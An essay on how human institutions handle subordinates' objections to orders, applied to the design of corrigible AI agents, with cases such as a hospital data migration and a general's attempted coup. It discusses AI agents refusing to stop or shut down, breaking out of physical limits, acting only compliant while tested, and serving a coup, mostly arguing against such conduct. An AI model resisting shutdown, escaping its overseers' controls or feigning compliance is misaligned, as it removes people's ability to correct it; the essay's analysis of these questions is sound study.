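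The Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in 2023, and a new government cancelled it in 2024. By then, according to the new home secretary, it had cost £700 million, and only four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily. No one was forcibly removed, so this does not prove that the plan would have failed to deter anyone. But Rycroft had only said that the evidence was too weak to justify the spending, and the published letters showed that Patel knew this when she approved the spending.

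A record can also help outsiders challenge a decision. In 1991, the accounting officer for overseas aid, Tim Lankester, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was poor value for money. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay anyway, which protected Lankester from blame. The National Audit Office later examined the project, and in 1994 a campaign group persuaded the High Court that the funding was unlawful.

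These grounds suit an AI agent better than those for remonstration, because they include waste and impracticality as well as illegality. The agent in the hospital could object that an order would destroy useful work without claiming that the order was illegal. An agent should also have a fixed list of recipients for its objections, as the accounting officer does, so that it cannot choose whichever journalist or politician would cause the most embarrassment.

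### Obey now, grieve later

Harry Shulman was the umpire who settled disputes between the Ford Motor Company and the United Auto Workers union. In 1944, he ruled that a union representative could not tell workers to disobey a supervisor's order that seemed to break the union's contract. The workers had to obey the order and then file a grievance, which is a formal complaint under the contract. Arbitrators later summed up the rule as "obey now, grieve later".

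Some workers thought they could ignore an order that clearly violated the contract. Shulman replied that what seems clear to one side may not seem clear to the other, and that neither side can be the final judge of the contract. The company and the union had created the grievance procedure for such disagreements. They had not limited it to doubtful cases, so a clear violation only gives the worker a stronger grievance.

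Shulman also argued that production has to continue while a dispute is being settled. In the decision's best-known phrase, "an industrial plant is not a debating society." Someone therefore has to be in charge, and he thought it should be the supervisors because they are responsible for production. He considered this fair to the workers because the grievance procedure could adequately compensate them if a supervisor abused this authority.

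The main exception is that a worker need not obey when doing so would involve an unusual health hazard or a similar sacrifice, because back pay cannot restore a lost hand. Shulman also made an exception for orders to do something criminal or otherwise unlawful. Otherwise, the employer may discipline a worker who refuses an order, even if the order turns out to have broken the contract.

Shulman's point about clear violations applies well to AI agents, since an agent with a flawed goal can be just as certain that it is right as an agent with a sound one. The argument about compensation is harder to apply. If the hospital agent obeys a mistaken order, the patients suffer the loss, and they have no grievance procedure with the operator. Requiring an agent to object and then obey is fair only if someone will read the objection and can repair the damage.

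### Who decides, and when

The three procedures compare as follows.

| | Remonstration | Ministerial direction | Obey now, grieve later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the objection? | The immediate superior, then the next one up | The minister who gave the instruction | Management, then a neutral arbitrator |
| Does the order wait? | Normally yes, but not in an emergency | Yes, until the minister issues a direction | No |
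| What record remains? | A written confirmation, if the official asks for one | A direction that the auditor receives and the department normally publishes | A grievance and any decision on it |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The superior who confirmed the order | The minister | The employer, who may have to compensate the worker |

Whether a disputed order waits depends largely on how much harm the delay would do. A building permit or a government payment can usually wait a few days, but a supervisor cannot stop an assembly line whenever somebody objects. German law makes the same distinction by requiring officials to act first in an emergency.

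In all three, the person in charge can settle the matter for the time being, however confident the subordinate is. A minister can end the delay with a single letter. Only the American procedure gives the final decision to someone outside the chain of command, and that decision comes after the worker has obeyed.

### Confirmation for an agent that bears no blame

The German and British procedures rely partly on the subordinate's fear of blame. A German official who says nothing may face discipline or a claim for damages, and a British accounting officer may face hostile questions in Parliament. A confirmation or direction removes that risk. An AI agent has no career, savings or freedom to lose, so avoiding blame gives it no reason to object.

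In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain that civil servants give up some freedom to act on personal convictions and in return bear little or no blame for acts that comply with the rules. This bargain works because people respond to penalties and rewards: they value their time and their jobs, and they do not want to go to prison. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that an office using AI must keep clear lines of accountability between humans. They argue that what they call "ethics sinks", arrangements that let responsibility disappear between people and machines, result from avoidable design decisions.

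An agent's duty to object would therefore have to come from its training or from fixed rules. One advantage is that the agent has no reason to object merely to protect itself. But its developer could protect itself by training the agent to ask for confirmation constantly, so that the customer would take the blame whenever something went wrong.

Even if a confirmation means nothing to the agent, it can change what the human does. Suppose the operator orders the agent to delete the hospital's old database, and the agent points out that nobody has checked the new one and that the deletion would be permanent. If the operator confirms the order, the hospital knows that the operator had this information. If something then goes wrong, the hospital can ask why the operator went ahead, and it cannot blame the mistake on a misunderstanding by the agent.

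For this to work, the confirmation must refer to the specific decision. A button marked "Are you sure?" shows only that somebody clicked it. A useful request would state what the agent is about to do, what harm it expects, and what the alternative is. The record would then include the operator's name, the answer and the time.

The operator also needs a way to check the agent's claims. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people whose work AI supports must be able to verify that the system is functioning correctly. If the agent says that 3,000 records will become unreadable, it should point the operator to the log that shows the unfinished batch. Otherwise the operator must rely on the agent's word, and the confirmation would make the decision look better informed than it was.

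The German procedure could work for the deletion with few changes. The agent would hold off and explain its concern to the operator. If the operator repeated the order, the agent would take the matter to a second person the hospital had chosen in advance, and would delete the database if that person confirmed the order. Waiting is relatively safe here because the agent does nothing in the meantime. If the operator said the deletion was urgent, the agent would carry it out at once and ask for written confirmation afterwards. An operator could abuse this shortcut, but the record would show who had called the deletion urgent.

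If the order is to stop copying records, the agent should obey first and object afterwards, because it would keep copying while it waited for an answer. Both the German emergency rule and Shulman's decision point towards stopping first. The agent would then report the 3,000 unreadable records and ask the operator to confirm in writing that the order was to stop in the middle of a batch. The hospital would learn from the answer whether the operator had known what the order would do.

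When an operator confirms an order, other people should remain responsible for what they did. Under the Bavarian office rules, staff who follow an instruction remain responsible for carrying it out as instructed. Similarly, an operator who confirms an order to stop takes responsibility for that decision, but the developer, or whoever set up the agent, should still answer for a design fault that makes every sudden stop destroy records.

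An agent that objects is also a poor substitute for human officials who object. Schmitz and Bryson draw on research suggesting that public offices benefit when their staff have different moral outlooks, because some people will question instructions that others would accept. In an office of a hundred people, one person's doubt is enough to start a remonstration. If the same AI model does the work of all hundred and fails to recognise that an order is unlawful, the order may go through without any objection.

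## When must a subordinate refuse?

Even the strictest duty to obey has exceptions. A German official who has remonstrated may still refuse an order to commit a recognisable crime, and the car workers whose disputes Harry Shulman arbitrated could refuse a task that was unlawful or unusually dangerous. Military law defines its exception with particular care, because a soldier can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying a criminal one.

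### Manifestly unlawful orders

Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which sets the rules for American military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty was lawful, so soldiers who disobey one do so at their own risk. The inference does not extend to a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime.

In 1995, an army medic named Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because he believed the order was unlawful. Despite this belief, a court-martial convicted him of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. The highest military appeals court upheld the conviction in 2001 and confirmed that the trial judge decides whether an order was lawful.

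Under a separate rule, soldiers who obey an unlawful order can plead that they were following orders, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. Lieutenant William Calley relied on this defence after his company killed hundreds of unarmed civilians at My Lai, in Vietnam, in March 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the killing, which the captain denied. The judge told the jury that such an order would not excuse Calley if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful, and in 1971 the jury convicted him of murdering at least 22 people.

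On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that an order's illegality should have to be clear even to a person of "the commonest understanding", so that a dull soldier would not be held to the standard of an average one. The Court of Military Appeals rejected the argument in 1973. It reasoned that the result would be the same under either standard, because anyone would know that it was illegal to kill infants and unarmed people who could not resist.

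Article 33 of the 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule. Obeying an order is a defence only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence is useful mainly to people accused of war crimes.

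Many orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly criminal. A soldier who carries out a doubtful order has a defence if it turns out to be illegal, but one who refuses it has none if it turns out to be legal. Soldiers therefore have an incentive to obey when in doubt and to refuse only in obvious cases. An Israeli military court described the obvious case in 1958, when it tried border policemen who had shot nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew that the villagers had not heard about. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it. A soldier is not required to refuse an order whose illegality only a legal expert could detect.

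The threshold is this high partly because subordinates see so little of the situation. An order to shell a house may look criminal to a gunner who does not know that enemy troops are firing from it. Armies also need soldiers to act together quickly, which they could not do if each had to form a legal opinion first. And it would be unfair to punish a private for missing a point on which lawyers disagree. These reasons do not apply when the wrong is obvious, since no secret intelligence could justify shooting infants.

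An AI agent's limited view of the situation and the possibility that its goals are flawed are both reasons to give it a high threshold for refusal. Fairness to the subordinate is not, because nobody can send an AI agent to prison. An AI agent may also know far more law than an ordinary soldier, and could probably find some legal defect in a large share of its orders. If it refused every time it found one, it would be supervising its overseers. It can instead raise subtle legal problems as objections and refuse only orders that any sensible person would recognise as criminal. An overseer can then tell quickly whether a refusal was justified.

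Suppose the operator in the hospital tells the agent to rewrite a dead patient's allergy record so that a fatal prescription looks like an innocent mistake. The agent should refuse, even if it does not know the relevant statute. It is hard to think of any hidden fact that would make the order acceptable.

### Lawful instructions and dangerous work

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, as a broker acts for a client. Section 8.09 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, requires agents to follow their principal's *lawful* instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the duty to obey the principal ranks below the duty to obey the law. Agents need not follow instructions that may expose them to criminal, civil or administrative penalties. If they break the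 law, the principal's order is no excuse. A principal also cannot enforce a contract in which the agent promised to do something illegal.

A broker therefore has much more room to refuse than a soldier. A broker may refuse any unlawful instruction, even if its illegality would not be obvious to a person of ordinary sense. The law can allow this because a client whose broker refuses can usually find another broker or go to court, and loses little in the meantime, whereas a commander in the middle of a battle cannot replace a platoon.

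Most AI agents work in conditions closer to the broker's than to the soldier's, which is an argument for letting them refuse more. But a model that misreads the law may inconvenience thousands of customers on the same day, rather than the one client affected by a broker's mistake. An agent that only suspects an instruction is illegal could say so and wait for someone with authority to answer, if waiting does no harm.

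American workers also have a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. The leading case, *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, began at an Ohio factory where a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor caught parts that fell from a conveyor. Maintenance workers had to walk on the screen to clear it, and in June 1974 one of them fell through and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman ordered two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, onto an old section of the screen. They had already complained to managers, and Deemer had contacted the government's safety inspectors the day before. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

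The two men relied on a regulation by the labour secretary. It protects workers who refuse a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time for the normal inspection procedure. Where possible, workers must first ask the employer to fix the problem. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in 1980 but stressed that it gives workers little power. They cannot order the employer to remove the hazard or clear other people out of the building, and the employer may discipline them if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

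An AI agent has no body to protect, but it could apply the same conditions when a task threatens other people. It would need evidence of serious danger, and it would raise the problem first if there was time. It would then decline only its own part in the work and leave its overseers in control, as Deemer and Cornwell left the foreman in control of the conveyor.

### Designing agents to follow the law

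O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to require AI agents to be "law-following", at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The second refusal matters because most people who give an agent a task say little about how to do it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The request is legal, but an agent might reach the target most easily by deceiving customers.

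The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its principal. A henchman may behave very well much of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because being stopped by the police would be worse than arriving late.

The main argument is that governments now depend on officials who might refuse orders. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the help of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them would refuse from conscience or fear of prosecution. If obedient AI agents did these jobs instead, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

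O'Keefe and colleagues also show how the victims of an illegal order could lose their remedy. Suppose a prisoner must take medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by using a forged doctor's note to make the pharmacist withhold the remaining doses. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff acted on a forged note and would not be liable either. In a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, nobody would owe the prisoner anything.

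Kolt also doubts that the pay, supervision and threat of punishment that principals use to keep human agents honest will work on AI agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which work at enormous speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure that makes AI agents visible to regulators and settles who is liable for them. For the same reason, O'Keefe and colleagues want to build the refusal into the agent.

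O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties without rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examined whether their proposal would work and found the legal problems easier to solve than the engineering ones. Hernandez Delgado points out that entities with duties but no rights of this kind already exist. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, yet they hold their own assets, answer to a regulator and can be sued or penalised. A regulator could license an AI agent in much the same way and take fines from money its developer had set aside.

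Nobody knows how to make a model follow the law reliably, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents will not do so by default. Hernandez Delgado worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent refuses illegal orders during testing but carries them out once supervision weakens. The agent must also know whether to follow the letter or the spirit of the law. If it follows the letter, it may look for loopholes that defeat the law's purpose. If it follows the spirit, it has to work out what that purpose is, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disputes over values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

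This objection is weakest for manifestly unlawful orders. A model can refuse to help poison somebody without a theory of statutory interpretation, and developers can test whether it does. The objection is much stronger for the broad compliance that O'Keefe and colleagues hope for, although even they do not want perfect obedience to every law. They think refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking, and they would perhaps let an agent take some actions that it thinks may be illegal.

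### The general and the legal opinion

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, describes two fictional cases that show how much depends on who decides what the law is. In both, General Rennick commands an army corps of drones, robots and driverless armoured vehicles. An AI system passes on his orders, and no human soldier has to cooperate.

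In the first case, Rennick tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders it to occupy the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications, and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

The AI should refuse, because an order to seize the government is about as clear a case for refusal as military law has. Rennick's explanation does not justify the order, since the leader of a coup would say exactly the same thing, and the law gives a general no power to remove a government he distrusts. Human soldiers in the same position would have a duty to disobey. If the AI simply transmitted the order, it would remove a protection that exists today only because a coup needs many people to carry it out.

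In the second case, Rennick supports his order with a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. The memorandum arrives by a route that the AI can verify. Its conclusion is that the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops inside the country in some emergencies, would permit the deployment. The AI thinks the reasoning is unsound, and it has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It does not know that the new head of the office is an associate of Rennick's.

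If the AI obeys, it may be carrying out a coup. If it refuses because it finds the legal argument weak, it puts its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate authority. An AI with a flawed goal could refuse any order it disliked on the same grounds.

The authority of an official opinion can be misused, as this office's history shows. In 2002, it advised that the CIA could lawfully use harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding. It withdrew its main opinion two years later. Congress then gave interrogators a defence if a person of ordinary sense would not have known that the officially approved methods were unlawful, and made good-faith reliance on legal advice an important factor in that test. That defence may be fair to a human interrogator who trusted the lawyers. But if every machine in an army deferred completely to one office, anyone who controlled the office could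 use a single memorandum to stop them all from refusing.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but then it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties its decision to a human institution. They see problems with prediction too, because many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, and the agent must ignore some factors that could affect a real verdict, such as the chance of bribing a judge. That restriction matters for Rennick's order, because a court sitting after a successful coup might well approve the order.

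Lack of legal skill is a smaller obstacle than it was. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 had earned nothing higher than a B in 2022. But legal skill doesn't give a model the authority to overrule the Justice Department, any more than it gives a military lawyer that authority.

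The AI can avoid most of this difficulty by asking whether the president has ordered the deployment. The Insurrection Act gives its power to the president, who must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. A memorandum concluding that a deployment *would* be lawful does not show that the president has ordered one. The AI can therefore keep the corps in its barracks and ask the president or the defence secretary for confirmation, through a channel that Rennick does not control. It does not have to claim that the office got the law wrong. No confirmation will come if Rennick is lying. If the emergency is real, the delay could lead to deaths, but the president can end it with one message.

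The president might confirm the order. The AI would then have to comply despite ordinary doubts about the legal reasoning, as a soldier would, and put those doubts on record. It should still refuse to jam Congress's communications or use the troops to keep its members out, because a legal opinion may settle whether a doubtful order is lawful but should not make an obvious crime acceptable.

Whoever decides what is legal for AI agents gains power over all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing the interpretation that every law-following agent uses, and suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should decide such disputes first. The agents may also shape the law themselves. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI systems to interpret and enforce law as well as obey it, and warns that legal doctrine could become more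 centralised and brittle, and easier for AI agents to alter. An agent that refused orders because of legal opinions from other AI systems would no longer be deferring to people.

A test of legality also misses some dangerous orders. In another of Davidson's cases, an AI receives a lawful instruction to connect a fully automated American military to one terminal. Thousands of officers now each command part of the force, but after the change anyone who held the terminal, including a thief, could command all of it. Under the law of manifestly unlawful orders alone, the AI would have no ground to refuse and could only warn its overseers and ask them to confirm.

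### Which refusals can a user override?

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose nearly the opposite of law-following AI. They think a machine should be able to refuse commands, but that its user should often be able to override the refusal, even when the command is illegal. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so a person who understands that a command breaks a rule, and accepts liability for it, may insist on it.

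Their scheme depends on why the machine refused.

| Reason for refusal | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | A household robot has an empty battery. | No |
| Danger to the user | The user accepts a risk to themselves. | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | An industrial robot would endanger workers nearby. | No |
| Danger to the machine | A robot taxi would damage itself by driving off-road. | In an emergency |
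| Illegality | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street. | Yes |
| Unethical or antisocial conduct | A user wants to send phishing emails. | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Another robot is due to clean up the spill. | In an emergency |

The machine must justify each refusal. If it refuses on safety grounds, for instance, it must provide a safety analysis. To override a refusal, the user must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability. If the command is illegal or unethical, the machine and the user must also discuss the objection before the user can override it.

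Slavkovik and colleagues treat danger to other people differently because the people at risk have not agreed to it and cannot override the command themselves. This is a good reason, and it explains why a passenger rushing to hospital may overrule a taxi about a U-turn on an empty road but may not order it through a crowd.

The same reason counts against other parts of the table, such as the one that lets a user override the machine's refusal to send phishing emails, whose victims have not agreed to anything either. Liability is also a weak safeguard against people who expect to escape it. General Rennick would gladly accept liability for his coup, because if it succeeded no court would hold him to it. An agent should therefore consider who would be harmed, and how badly, before it lets a user override its refusal by signing for liability. Legality and harm to others are both imperfect tests,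 but the clearest cases for refusal, such as My Lai, fail both.

A corrigible agent can make refusals that the user cannot override, but only if they are refusals to act. In the hospital, the agent might class the loss of 3,000 records as a danger to patients. If it then treated its objection to stopping as one that no user could override, the operator could not stop it.

### Intelligent disobedience

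Guide dogs learn to disobey the command "forward" when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. The dog can see a danger that its blind handler cannot, the danger is immediate, and the dog can prevent the harm by staying still.

Slavkovik and colleagues are not quite consistent about this case. Their table allows users to override a refusal that protects only themselves, but elsewhere they write that the owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to send it in front of a car. Perhaps the difference is that a person cannot accept a risk they do not know about. Unlike a dog, though, a robot could tell the handler that there is a car.

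In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) wants AI systems to have a similar ability. A machine could decide when to use it by following five steps from Mirsky's earlier work with Peter Stone. The machine keeps track of a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the immediate instruction and infers the handler's plan for carrying it out. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with the instruction's purpose or the standing goal. If it finds a conflict, it mediates, which may mean suggesting another plan, asking a question or overriding the command.

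A machine that considers the person's plan as well as the current order can raise a problem before it has to refuse. Suppose a handler asks a guide robot to take the next turn, which is safe, but the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. The robot can suggest a different route while there is still time to choose one, and the handler may then never give the order that the robot would have refused.

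An agent facing a correction is most likely to go wrong when it guesses the operator's plan. The hospital agent might infer that the operator has forgotten about the unfinished batch, when the operator is trying to cut off an intruder. The agent would then find a conflict that does not exist. It can still use the five steps to write a useful objection, but overriding the command because of such a guess would be a mistake.

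Mirsky ranks disobedience by how much autonomy the machine has, and the higher levels go beyond refusal. A grammar checker may suggest a correction, and a guide dog may ignore an order to cross. At the next level, the machine temporarily takes control from the person, as a dog does when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. Beyond that, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A fully autonomous machine could reject its whole mission.

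A corrigible agent can make suggestions, and it can decline to act, as the guide dog does. Taking control is acceptable only if the overseer has agreed to it beforehand, as the handler has by training with the dog. Breaking through the fence is resistance, even for a good cause. The robot may be right about the explosives, but people put up the fence because they could not be sure that the robot's judgement would always be right. A robot that leaves whenever it sees a good enough reason makes the fence useless.

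### Refusing to stop

Nearly all of these rules concern orders to do something, which a subordinate can refuse by not acting. The order was to shoot in Calley's case, to walk onto the screen in Deemer and Cornwell's, and to step into the road in the guide dog's.

An order to stop rarely forces anyone to do wrong. A soldier would not normally commit a crime by obeying an order to cease fire, and no rule about manifestly unlawful orders would justify the hospital agent in continuing to copy records after being told to stop.

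Wrongly refusing to stop is also much more serious than wrongly refusing to act, which delays the work or leaves it to somebody else. When an agent wrongly refuses to stop, the harm continues, and the people who could have ended it may no longer be able to. Suppose Rennick's corps is already on the road to Washington when the president orders it to halt. An AI that believes foreign agents control the president might keep going to save the country. It would be acting on Rennick's story, which it may believe only because he told it.

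The prison case is an exception, because withholding the prisoner's medicine is illegal even though it looks like doing nothing. Suppose an AI agent runs the prison pharmacy and the warden tells it to stop giving this prisoner the drug. The agent would keep working and use its position to withhold medicine from someone who needs it. The warden's order is therefore an instruction about how to do the job, and the agent should refuse it as it would refuse an order to give the wrong drug.

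If the warden orders the agent itself to shut down, the agent should obey, because it cannot reliably tell a vindictive warden from one who has just learned that the pharmacy system is mixing up prescriptions. It should first make sure that staff can open the medicine cabinet without it, and as it stops it should tell the medical staff which prisoners are due a dose and when. The nurses can then give the prisoner the next dose themselves.

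## What do lawyers, engineers, nurses and pilots do when overruled?

Most professionals sometimes lose an argument with a superior about something important. A company may insist on a contract that its lawyer thinks is illegal, or a surgeon may dismiss a nurse's worry about a dose. These professionals owe duties to someone besides the person giving the orders, so their professions need rules for where to take a concern when that person won't listen. Developers have to settle the same question for an AI agent.

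### The organisation as client

Suppose a hospital's finance director tells the hospital's lawyer to help bill insurers for treatments that never happened. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), the lawyer's client is the hospital, and the finance director is only one of the people who act for it. The rule is part of a model code on which most American states base their rules for lawyers.

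A hospital's lawyer normally takes instructions from its officers because the hospital cannot give them itself. But the officers hold their authority in order to serve the hospital, and fraudulent bills could ruin it. If the director were the client, the lawyer would owe loyalty and secrecy to the person causing the damage. In *Duties to Organizational Clients*, Simon (2016) calls the mistake of conflating an organisation with its senior managers the "Managerialist Fallacy".

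An organisation's lawyer must act on learning that someone in the organisation is breaking the law in a way likely to injure it substantially, if the violation breaches a legal duty to the organisation or could make it liable. The comments in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client* explain how. The lawyer may start by asking the person to reconsider or to get another legal opinion. If the person had honestly misunderstood the law and now accepts the advice, the matter can end there. If the person persists, the lawyer must take the matter to someone higher, and if necessary to the board. In a serious or urgent case, the lawyer may have to do this without speaking to the person first. A lawyer who is fired for taking these steps must make sure the board knows about the firing.

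The lawyer may tell outsiders only if the board insists on, or fails to deal with in time, a clear violation of the law, and the lawyer reasonably believes the violation is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. Even then, the lawyer may reveal only what is needed to prevent the injury. The Bar Association added this permission in 2003, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. It does not cover lawyers hired to investigate a claim of wrongdoing against the organisation or to defend the organisation against one, because the organisation could not speak freely to them if they might disclose what it said. Lawyers in Washington, D.C. do not have this permission, because the D.C. Bar left it out of the local version of the rule.

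A lawyer ordinarily has to accept a decision that is merely unwise, even if it involves serious risk. The lawyer may still bring it to the board's attention if it is important enough. An ill-timed order to stop copying patient records would be this kind of decision.

An AI agent could likewise treat the hospital as its overseer and the operator as someone who speaks for the hospital. It would then have a reason to report an operator who ordered a fraud. But an agent with a flawed goal could misuse this idea by claiming to understand the hospital's true interests better than anyone who works there. Rule 1.13 gives lawyers little room to make that claim, because the hospital's authorised decision-makers determine its interests unless they break the law, and the board has the last word inside the organisation.

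The operator should also know about this arrangement beforehand. When an organisation's interests conflict with an officer's, the organisation's lawyer must explain to the officer who the client is. Chambers' *organizational lawyers and the organization constituent divide* explains that a lawyer can advise an organisation only through individuals, who may mistake the advice for personal legal help. The Bar Association issued an opinion on this problem in January 2025. An operator who talks to an agent all day could easily make the same mistake, and would reasonably feel betrayed if the agent then reported the conversation to the board.

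### Arguable questions

Junior lawyers answer for their own misconduct even if a supervisor ordered it. Rule 5.2, printed with comments in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.2. Responsibilities of a subordinate lawyer*, makes an exception for arguable questions. Suppose a junior lawyer and a supervisor disagree about whether their firm can represent two clients whose interests may conflict. If both views are reasonable, the supervisor decides, and the junior who follows that decision has not broken the rules even if a disciplinary body later disagrees with it. If the question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers are equally responsible for following it.

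The comments on the rule in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 5. Law Firms and Associations* add that a junior lawyer who believes the supervisor's answer would break the rules must tell the supervisor.

*The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct* contends that the rule applies to so few cases that it is hard to invent one, and that juniors should not escape liability for following unethical instructions. This criticism matters less for an AI agent, which gains nothing from escaping liability. The agent can still use the rule's distinction to decide when to give way. It should ask whether a competent person could reasonably hold the overseer's view, even if the agent finds that view unconvincing. An instruction to stop a migration halfway through a batch easily passes this test because there are several sensible reasons to do it, but an instruction to forge a dead patient's allergy record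 fails.

### Withdrawing from a case

A lawyer can also stop representing a client. Under Rule 1.16, in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, lawyers must withdraw if continuing would break the law or their professional rules, or if a client persists in using their services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has discussed it with the client. Lawyers may withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. However, a court can order a lawyer to continue.

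A lawyer does not have to withdraw when a client only suggests something illegal. In its comments, the American Bar Association explains that clients sometimes do this hoping that the lawyer has no professional obligation to refuse. A lawyer who does withdraw need not expose the client. If a court asks why, it should normally be enough to say that professional considerations require the withdrawal.

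Lawyers who withdraw must give reasonable notice, allow the client time to find someone else, and hand over the client's papers. An AI agent that declines a task could similarly leave its files in order and explain how far it got, which would make it much easier for someone else to take over.

A client can dismiss a lawyer at any time, with or without a reason, which is the closest thing in these rules to an off switch. Even if the dismissal is unfair, the lawyer must take all reasonable steps to limit the damage to the client. The comments make an exception for clients with severely diminished mental capacity. The lawyer should then help the client consider the consequences, and may take protective action. This exception would be dangerous in an AI agent, which might decide that an overseer who wanted to shut it down was not thinking clearly.

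### Engineers and public safety

The National Society of Professional Engineers' (NSPE) *Code of Ethics for Engineers* puts the public ahead of the client. It requires engineers whose judgement is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Lawyers, by contrast, are allowed but not required to tell outsiders in order to protect the client.

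Engineers have a limited duty to report, and must otherwise keep their clients' information confidential. If they merely think that a project will fail, they must tell the client but need not tell anyone else. If a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, they must refuse to sign or complete the plans, notify the proper authorities and withdraw.

NSPE has applied the code to an engineer who warned a town supervisor about a dangerous building. It approved of the warning and said the engineer should also write to the building's new owner. If nobody dealt with the danger within a set time, the engineer would have to go to county or state building officials. In another NSPE case, a supervisor overruled an engineer who had rejected a shipment of products. The engineer took the concern to senior management, and the supervisor fired the engineer for insubordination. The engineer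 contacted a federal agency only after being fired.

The best-known case of overruled engineers shows what can happen when a warning doesn't reach the people making the final decision. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. They feared the rubber seals in the boosters would fail. After NASA staff objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed and seven people died. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' opposition.

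An AI agent working for a hospital would have the same reason as an engineer to take a concern beyond its client, since the patients would suffer most from a bad decision. But the phrase "such other authority as may be appropriate" leaves a great deal to the engineer's judgement. An agent with that freedom could misunderstand an order and send confidential records to the police, so it needs a fixed list of recipients, as a British accounting officer has.

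### Challenging twice

The American government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches hospital teams how to object quickly. In AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a team member whose concern is ignored must voice it at least twice. If the result is still unacceptable, the team member takes it to a supervisor, and further up if necessary, and tells the rest of the team that they have asked for more help. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern. AHRQ recommends reserving the rule for situations with a high risk of harm.

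AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* gives staff three increasingly strong statements to use in order: they are *concerned*, they are *uncomfortable*, and there is a *safety* issue. Suppose a doctor decides to send a heart-attack patient home, and a nurse then finds that the patient's blood pressure and heart rate have risen sharply. The nurse might say, "I'm concerned about these readings." If the doctor brushes this aside, the nurse could add, "I'm uncomfortable sending the patient home before we know the cause," and finally, "This is a safety issue." Because the whole team has learned the same phrases, everyone knows how serious the third one is.

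AHRQ's *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion* uses this patient to show that an objection need not accuse anyone of a mistake. The doctor made a sound decision, and the nurse has new information that may change it. The hospital agent is in the nurse's position when it knows about a half-finished batch. AHRQ also advises staff to propose a solution, which the agent could do by offering to finish the batch in 40 seconds.

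Any team member may also "stop the line", which means halting work immediately because of an essential safety breach. The rule lets even the most junior person in the room stop the work, but it doesn't let anyone continue after someone else has called a halt. An AI agent could safely have the same power over its own work in most settings, although stopping suddenly in the middle of an operation might harm the patient.

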